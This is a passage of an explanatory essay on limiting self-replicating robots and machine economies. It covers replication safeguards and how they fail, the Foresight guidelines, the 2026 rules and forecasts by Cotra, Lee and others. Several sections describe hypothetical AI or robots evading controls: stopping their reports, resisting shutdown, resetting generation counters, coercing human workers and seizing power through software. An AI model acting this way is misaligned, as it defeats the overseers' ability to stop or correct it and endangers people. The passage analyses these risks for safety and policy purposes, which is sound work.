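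Eiben and colleagues expect people to monitor the facility but do not say whether a company, a government or an independent inspector should run it. Their proposal assumes the operator would notice a problem and be willing to stop production. A company that earns money on every robot would have a reason to delay. The proposal would also work only if every facility were controlled this way, since a competitor could open one without a shutdown switch. If robots ran the facility themselves, people might not be able to reach the switch.

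The four researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They adopt a test from two philosophers, under which people have meaningful control only if the system serves human interests and at least one person understands how it works and why it matters morally. A central facility would help meet the first condition, but they say nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second.

Evolving robots might also escape the controls. Eiben and colleagues think it very unlikely that robots would reproduce outside the facility, but more realistic that they would stop reporting what they were doing. They suggest fitting every robot with a data recorder like an aircraft's black box. Robots could also evolve big eyes or pleasant sounds that made people reluctant to switch them off. Designers could try to build robots with no wish to reproduce independently, but staff would have to check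 that every new robot also lacked that wish.

An earlier paper by Ellery and Eiben, *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, is less favourable to central production. It considers full-size machines that would build an industry on the Moon. Each machine would produce two more per generation, giving about two million after 13 generations. Ellery and Eiben judge it impractical to build them all in central facilities, because that would prevent the exponential growth that is the reason for wanting such machines. They propose several weaker safeguards instead.

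### Other ways to limit copying

Some of the measures in this table would prevent copying altogether, while others would only prevent changes in the copies.

| Measure | Designed mainly for | What it prevents | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding an ingredient | Lunar factories and microscopic machines | New machines | Substitutes, stockpiles or another supplier |
| Broadcasting instructions | Microscopic machines | Copying without permission | Stored instructions or a hijacked transmitter |
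| Making altered copies fail | Lunar factories and microscopic machines | Inherited errors | Deliberate changes |
| Counting generations | Lunar factories and space probes | Endless descendants | A broken counter |
| Limiting power or sites | Any size | Fast growth in one place | Independent power or a move elsewhere |

Ellery and Eiben propose two stores that people could close to withhold ingredients the machines need. One would hold salt shipped from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without salt, the machines could not make transparent glass, certain motor magnets or some of the chemicals they need to refine metals. The other, near the Moon's south pole, would hold tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material.

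The two engineers note that salt would not work as a control on Mars, and it would be useless on Earth, where the sea is full of it. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent on Earth, as long as robots cannot make their own. A central store also becomes a traffic bottleneck as the population grows. Owners would then be tempted to open more stores, which would make the supply harder to cut off.

One way to limit reproduction is to broadcast the building instructions, so that no machine carries the plans for making another. Freitas and Merkle favour this arrangement for microscopic assemblers. A central computer sends each step as the machines need it, and they stop building when the signal stops. Similarly, a living cell's nucleus sends out instructions that up to ten million ribosomes follow to make proteins.

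The idea could also work for full-size robots. In a 1980 study, NASA considered a lunar factory that people would direct from Earth. But a robot with a large memory could record the instructions, and one with enough engineering knowledge might work them out for itself. Attackers could also seize the transmitter, just as they could seize a fleet's update channel.

Ellery and Eiben would restrict communication further. Their machines could receive messages but not send any to each other, and their neural networks would not learn after manufacture. This would rule out fleet learning and might make the robots much less useful. They admit that it would also be difficult in practice, because each machine's circuits need some adjustment for small manufacturing differences.

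**Making altered copies fail.** Encryption can make a design unusable if it changes, so that an altered copy cannot reproduce. Error correction instead repairs the change. A simple method stores three copies of the design and takes a majority vote on every bit. If each stored bit has a probability *p* of being wrong, the vote gives the wrong answer with probability

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If a design has a billion bits and *p* is one in a million, a copy made without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. With voting, only about one copy in 330 would contain any, but a population of a million would still include about 3,000 faulty copies. Ellery and Eiben want an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, which would leave about one faulty copy in that population. More efficient codes than voting can get much closer to that rate.

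This would make accidental evolution very slow, but a person or robot could still deliberately issue a new design. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could fully control learning or evolution in a machine capable of them, and they consider partial control more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of safety.

**Counting generations.** *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) takes the idea of a generation counter from biology. The protective ends of human chromosomes get shorter each time a cell divides, and most cells stop after about 50 divisions. Fifty doublings would turn one robot into about 10¹⁵, so robots would need a much lower limit. A limit of ten doublings would allow one robot to become at most 1,024.

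A counter that limits how many times a robot can reproduce could fail, as a similar limit on cell division does in cancer. Between 85% and 90% of human tumours produce an enzyme that rebuilds the chromosome ends, so their cells can keep dividing. A robot whose counter stuck would keep reproducing after the others had stopped, and its descendants could inherit the fault. Error correction could make such faults rarer, but anyone able to rewrite the software could still reset the counter.

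**Limiting power or sites.** A grid operator could limit a robot factory's electricity. A 100-megawatt connection supplies 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough to make about 46,000 robots if each took 19 megawatt-hours, the upper estimate given earlier. The limit would work until the robots built their own power station. A government could also restrict factories to licensed sites, but it would have to find and close any unlicensed ones.

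### The Foresight guidelines

The most detailed set of safety rules for replicators came from nanotechnology. *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) presents voluntary rules from a 1999 workshop held by the Foresight Institute, a Californian group that promotes the field, and a partner organisation. The rules say that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Developers should keep copied information free of errors, discourage evolution and record every replication. Devices might depend on an artificial fuel or carry a termination date.

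Error-free copying, records and termination dates would suit robots of ordinary size. Making them depend on artificial fuel would work less well, because such robots could run on electricity from many sources.

Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, wanted governments to ban replicators that are not "inherently safe". They call a replicator inherently safe if it cannot evolve and does not compete with living things for resources. Large robots might meet the first condition but would have difficulty meeting the second. A microscopic assembler could need only a simple industrial chemical, but a growing robot industry needs land and probably water that people and wildlife also use.

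Freitas and Merkle are optimistic partly because people have managed living replicators, from yeast to horses, for thousands of years. The comparison works best for species that people can fence in or starve. Invasive species have been much harder to manage, and robots that can plan might be even harder to control.

*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006, version 6) recommends the simpler precaution of manufacturing with specialised tools combined in a factory, none of which would work outside that system. Manufacturers therefore do not need machines that can reproduce independently. Current robot factories work this way.

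Companies could create a self-replicating system without intending to. One might automate its mines, another its chip plants and a third its robot factories. If the three traded, they could eventually produce everything needed for another set of mines and factories without human labour. A ban on "machines that copy themselves" might not cover such a system, because no single company would have built a replicator. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues more generally that self-replication is a poor criterion for judging whether a machine could run out of control or be hijacked.

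### Cost, competition and visibility

Competition would make all these limits harder to maintain. Suppose that two companies start with equal robot populations. One population doubles every 12 months, and the other takes 10% longer, or 13.2 months, because people inspect each new factory. After ten years, the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second about 545-fold, so the company that inspects its factories has little more than half as many robots as its competitor.

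Countries would face the same temptation. Jacobstein warns that overly strict treaties could put the nations that obey them at an economic and military disadvantage, and that developers might ignore rules they considered too strict. A ban that worked on 99.99% of developers would still leave the other 0.01% free to continue.

The computer scientist Bill Joy nevertheless argued that people should give up research that could lead to microscopic replicators, and the writers Bill McKibben and Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). Ellery thinks such restraint is unlikely for self-replicating machines because they would be so useful.

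Robots of ordinary size would be hard to hide, which is the best reply to the competition argument. An AI model fits on a small drive, but the mines, smelters and power stations that robots would need to reproduce stay in one place and show up in satellite images. Governments already license many such sites and could inspect or tax them.

Controls on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent for limiting robot reproduction. Jacobstein says international cooperation has limited the spread of these weapons to some extent, helped by the scarcity of the raw materials. He expects similar controls to work less well for molecular manufacturing, which could use carbon from almost anywhere. Large robots fall somewhere between the two, because iron and silicon are common but few factories make advanced chips.

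A dangerous robot factory might stay open even after it was detected, because it might look just like a profitable one and the government responsible might want the jobs, taxes or weapons it provided. Inspectors would need to know how much of the supply chain ran without people, which a satellite image cannot show.

If a government took two years to agree on a response, a robot population that doubled every year would be four times as large by then, and one that doubled every three months would be 256 times as large. Visibility therefore helps most if governments set limits before growth begins, while owners and suppliers still obey them.

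### Would a prudent civilisation build such machines?

Astronomers have argued since the 1980s about whether an intelligent species would hold back from building replicators. The physicist Frank Tipler considered a space probe that copies itself at each star it reaches and sends the copies on to others. Such probes could explore the galaxy in about 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), and only one civilisation would have to launch them. Since nobody has found such a probe, Tipler concluded that no other intelligent beings exist.

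Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no sensible civilisation would build self-replicating probes. As Centauri Dreams recounts, they compared the probes to viruses that would endanger their makers and everyone else. They also argued that unchecked probes would by now have consumed much of the galaxy's raw material, assuming the probes copied themselves much faster than Tipler had supposed. According to Science Frontiers, some readers of *Physics Today* had raised similar doubts in 1982, including a worry that radiation in space might alter the probes' programs and objectives.

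Sagan and Newman's explanation requires every civilisation able to build the probes to refrain. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that nuclear weapons are suicidal too, yet people built tens of thousands of them. Freitas argued in 1983 that the absence of visible probes rules out only greedy, conspicuous ones. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) reports that neither side clearly won the debate.

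The lack of visible probes is weak evidence about whether people would restrain themselves, because there may be no other civilisations, or the probes may be too hard to build, or they may be few and quiet. Technical safeguards might make building them seem less reckless, but Ellery notes that withholding supplies would not work on an interstellar probe, which leaves error correction as the remaining safeguard. On Earth, people who doubted that a competitor was restraining itself could still inspect its factories or cut off its supplies.

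### Rules in 2026

The best-known limit on AI replication is a statement signed by experts, not a law. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states in its first red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create other systems of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve and help. According to AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the statement in Beijing in March 2024, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

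The statement does not mention robots or factories. A robot that built another robot would cross the red line only if it also installed its own AI model in the new body without permission. Robots could also avoid copying a model by connecting every new body to one already running on a central server. The scientists who signed the statement asked governments to register powerful models and make developers prove that their systems would not cross the red lines, but the statement is not binding.

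The European Union's AI Act, which does have legal force, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its preamble gives models that copy themselves as an example of such a risk. Like the Beijing statement, this example is about software.

The EU's machinery rules cover physical robots, but mainly to protect people from unsafe machines. A new Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, also covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. It makes a person or company legally responsible for each machine, including machines a manufacturer builds for its own use. Robots that reproduced without an owner could not meet that requirement, so regulators would have grounds to act against them. However, the regulation does not limit how many robots a company may build or require people to take part in building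 them.

China published a framework for humanoid-robot standards in early 2026. It covers shared foundations, computing, components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. None of these headings is specific to robots that build robots. Technical standards also usually govern a product's design and testing rather than how many units exist.

In 2003, a nanotechnology bill in the U.S. House of Representatives called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, according to Freitas and Merkle. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing.

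Ordinary laws on property, planning, pollution and workplace safety would still apply to robot-run mines and factories, and officials could use them to stop many harmful projects one at a time. But a company that obeyed all these laws could keep adding robot-run factories, because officials generally apply them to each site separately, without considering how fast the whole robot population is growing.

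## How likely is the whole scenario, and how soon could it happen?

Nobody appears to have published a probability for the whole scenario. The closest forecasts concern its first premise, machines that can sustain and copy themselves without people, and they differ by decades. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers such machines more likely than not by early 2036. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives them less than a 10% chance within 20 years. A self-sustaining machine economy would cause the catastrophe only if its goals also ignored people and nobody could stop it.

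### Multiplying the premises

The scenario requires all four of its premises to hold. If each had an even chance and none affected the others, the chance of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The general rule allows for premises that do affect each other:

P(1, 2, 3 and 4) = P(1) · P(2 | 1) · P(3 | 1, 2) · P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Here P(2 | 1) is the chance that the second premise holds if the first one does.

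Sceptics often object that AI threatens humanity only through a long chain of if-then steps, so one failure anywhere would prevent the disaster. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report this objection in *AI Risk Skepticism* and reply that AI already does harm and that the danger grows as systems become more complex. That may be true of AI in general, but it doesn't make robots any more likely to run a copper mine without people.

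One capable AI could make several of the scenario's premises true at once. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so he thinks industry mainly lacks a competent controller. The same AI could also plan supply chains and design better robots.

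The probabilities in this table are invented to show how much this matters. They assume a 50% chance that such an AI arrives in the period under discussion.

| Premise | If the AI arrives | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production without people | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Fast shared learning | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Growth that people cannot reverse | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Goals that give people no weight | 20% | 20% | 20% |
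| All four | 10.2% | 0.02% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the four averages gives 1.8%, about a third of the correct answer. Leaving out fast shared learning, the least essential premise, raises the result to 6.5%.

Dependence can also make the scenario less likely. Companies would presumably hand their factories only to AI systems they trusted. If their tests caught half the systems with dangerous goals before the handover, either result would fall by half.

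The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have about a 35% chance of all happening. A sceptic could divide production into mining, smelting, chipmaking and so on, and get a tiny probability, even though one general-purpose robot worker might do all of these jobs. Cotra expects machines to learn many physical jobs together, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

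*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, takes this reasoning furthest. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that separate estimates of its limits no longer hold. The scenario's likelihood and timing would then depend almost entirely on whether and when that self-improvement begins.

Physical work might not speed up so easily. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, lists six constraints on advanced AI. One is that developing new hardware often requires physical experiments, which take time however fast the AI is. He concludes that a single AI could dominate all others by gathering computing power only under many stringent conditions. The robot scenario could also develop without a dominant AI, from what Takahashi calls an ecosystem, a network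 of AI systems that nobody can shut down because people rely on it. He gives no probability for either outcome.

### Does machines' need for people protect them?

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. This is what we earlier called complete closure, and it includes the data centres that run the AI. Over longer periods, the machines would also have to replace materials that ran out and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage electricity grids.

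Until machines can do all this, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. Cotra accepts this as a limit on deliberate extinction, but she doesn't think it makes people safe in the meantime. An AI could manipulate or coerce some people into building what it lacks. It could also hold lasting control over the world while people still did essential physical work.

Dependence also gives machines a reason to protect only the people they need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Even 80 million would be 1% of the world's eight billion. Those workers also need farmers, doctors and teachers. If each worker relied on nine others, the total would be 800 million, or a tenth of humanity. Dependence would give machines no reason to protect everyone else, such as a herder whose well dries up beside a mine.

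Cotra thinks the number of people needed to keep the machines going could fall to a few thousand, who would fill small gaps in the work of millions of robots. These people could be coerced or willing. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, because the remaining jobs would be spread across the world. For example, if a machine in a Chilean mine can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be in Chile to do the other 1%.

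The remaining workers might have little bargaining power. Lee accepts that an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doesn't think people would put up with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, expects many to accept it for pay. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI could coach unskilled builders through their phones, with each builder "kind of like a 'moist robot'". An employer can easily replace someone who only follows instructions from an earpiece, unlike a technician who alone understands a furnace and can stop production by walking out.

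Unwritten expertise may keep skilled people necessary for longer. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of technicians would no longer be there to say which settings prevent which faults. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. Her first point is convincing for chip plants, where demand already exceeds capacity, but less so for their many obscure suppliers, where automation is less profitable.

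In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in which industry could come to need people less. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines can produce some output without people, "parity" when losing the machines would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. A machine economy that built 100 robots a day with human help and five without it would have reached adequacy, but there would still be a strong reason to keep the workers. If it could build 110 a day without them, it would have reached supremacy, and there would be a reason to remove them.

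Competition would push companies through these stages. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as fast as they can. Once the technology works, she expects regulation and physical obstacles to add no more than a couple of years. If she is right, the machines' dependence on people would delay the danger, but that dependence would last only where people deliberately kept control of something the machines needed.

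The robots' dependence on human workers also protects people only if the robots plan ahead. Robots that valued only steel might drain the river that supplies the town where their chip supplier's workers live. They would run short of chips only after the town had lost its water.

### Software first or robots first?

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI companies to automate AI research before most other work, and so create an AI far smarter than any person while the outside world still looks much as it does now. That AI, or the company running it, would then have reason to acquire robots to help it earn money, win wars or take power. People could therefore lose control while robots were still rare.

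Cotra's work suggests that robots would still matter even if an AI could seize control early with software and human helpers. The AI could not survive without people until it had machines to maintain its power stations and chip plants. Those machines need not be humanoid robots.

If software took control first, local safeguards might fail before any robot population had grown large. A planning office can refuse a robot factory, but that power helps little if the officials follow the AI's advice or depend on its payments. A software attack that wrecked the power grid would be a different kind of catastrophe, since it could kill many people without any robots. It would also shut down the data centres that the AI ran on.

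Many researchers also question the image of humanoids building humanoids. *Toward deep automation* calls it "cartoonish" and argues that machines can make more machines without hordes of robots building robots. Lee expects companies to prefer cheaper specialised machines, with a person to carry parts and handle repairs. Automated factories of this kind could still form a replicator, which anyone counting only humanoids could miss.

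*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, discusses three phases of industrial growth: AI first directs human workers, then machines replicate by themselves, and finally manufacturers build things atom by atom. Cotra thinks the robot phase might not have to come first, because a very intelligent AI could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to assign this route a very low probability, while Lee thinks such a technology could take decades. This route would make the danger more like grey goo, and monitoring mines and factories would give little warning of it.

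### Forecasts of capable robots and machine economies

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots industry could build. The table compares their estimate with forecasts by Cotra, Lee and Kokotajlo.

| Source | Subject | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI that could survive and multiply without people | Possible within 5 years of January 2026, more likely than not within 10 | Judgement about progress in AI and automation |
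| Lee | The same | Under 10% within 20 years; median of 50 years; 10–20% chance of never | Comparison with self-driving cars and delivery robots |
| Denain and Rivière | Humanoids built per year, if demand surges at the end of 2027 | 1.5–3 million by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable"; 5–10 million plausible | Parts supply, construction times and past surges |
| Kokotajlo, on 80,000 Hours | Building a robot economy once superintelligent AI exists | About a year | Wartime industry, sped up about five times |

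Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about the physical machines AI would need. In her newsletter, Cotra expects AI to reach supremacy in AI research in roughly five years. She thinks production without people would then mostly require installing AI widely and making enough machines for it to operate.

Lee thinks making and maintaining those machines is the slow part. Six years before the debate, he wrote about a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunch on a university campus and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He adds that a humanoid whose elbow motor fails after a week costs too much to use, however clever it is. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after a prototype matches people before there are 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable robots. If that prototype arrived in 2030, there would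 be that many robots between 2040 and 2050.

Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, summarises another reason to expect slow progress, from roboticist Rodney Brooks. Human touch is so complex that engineers may not have sensors that can record the signals a robot would need to learn it. Others reply that robots can use different senses, as self-driving cars supplement cameras with lidar, but neither argument includes a date.

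Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The tightest limit they find on robot production is the supply of gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Manufacturers worldwide make about three million gearboxes of one precision type a year, and each humanoid in their model needs six, so current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, though they expect suppliers to expand. Building ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 very large factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 staff, not counting the people who make the parts.

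These estimates don't cover when robots will become that capable. They also assume that people run the factories, and mostly leave out robots that help build robots, which could make production grow faster after the first few years.

Kokotajlo's one-year estimate assumes both a superintelligent AI and a wartime effort. Denain and Rivière note that the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War. With the fivefold speed-up Kokotajlo expects from a superintelligent AI, that would take about ten months, close to his estimate. But he bases the speed-up on the reasoning that the best industrialists far outpace their rivals, so a superintelligent AI should far outpace the best industrialists. A new factory in China takes six to nine months when builders hurry, so a fivefold speed-up would mean finishing one in five to eight weeks. Kokotajlo argues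 that the wartime examples already include delays from regulation and shortages. This is a fair answer about permits, but better management would not make concrete set faster.

The best-known dates from the AI Futures Project are about software. Its scenario *AI 2027* has AI taking over by 2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as close to their mode, the single most likely course of events, which can still be unlikely. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's more recent *AI 2040: Plan A* is a proposal for slowing AI development (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), so its date is not a prediction.

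We cannot estimate the likelihood or timing of the whole scenario just from surveys that ask experts when general AI will arrive, because a machine economy also needs enough working robots, mines and chip plants. Binder expects industry to grow explosively once general AI exists, but writes that nobody knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

If the scenario requires production entirely without people, it can be no more likely than robot self-sufficiency. Lee's figures therefore imply a chance of catastrophe below 10% within 20 years, even before considering the robots' goals or whether people could control them. Cotra's figures put the upper limit above 50% by 2036, so a low estimate would have to rest mostly on doubts about the other premises. A version in which robots still relied on a few thousand obedient workers could come sooner than either forecast suggests.

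Lee has said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. Output in 2026 has been doubling about every seven months, which looks like such a rise. However, Denain and Rivière call the current growth "probably anomalous" because it starts from a tiny base and little of it comes from robots doing useful work.

Cotra would watch progress in robot hands, production rates and the automation of chip plants. She also wants someone to map the whole AI industry and track how many people it needs. A fall from tens of millions to thousands would be a warning even if every factory still needed staff.
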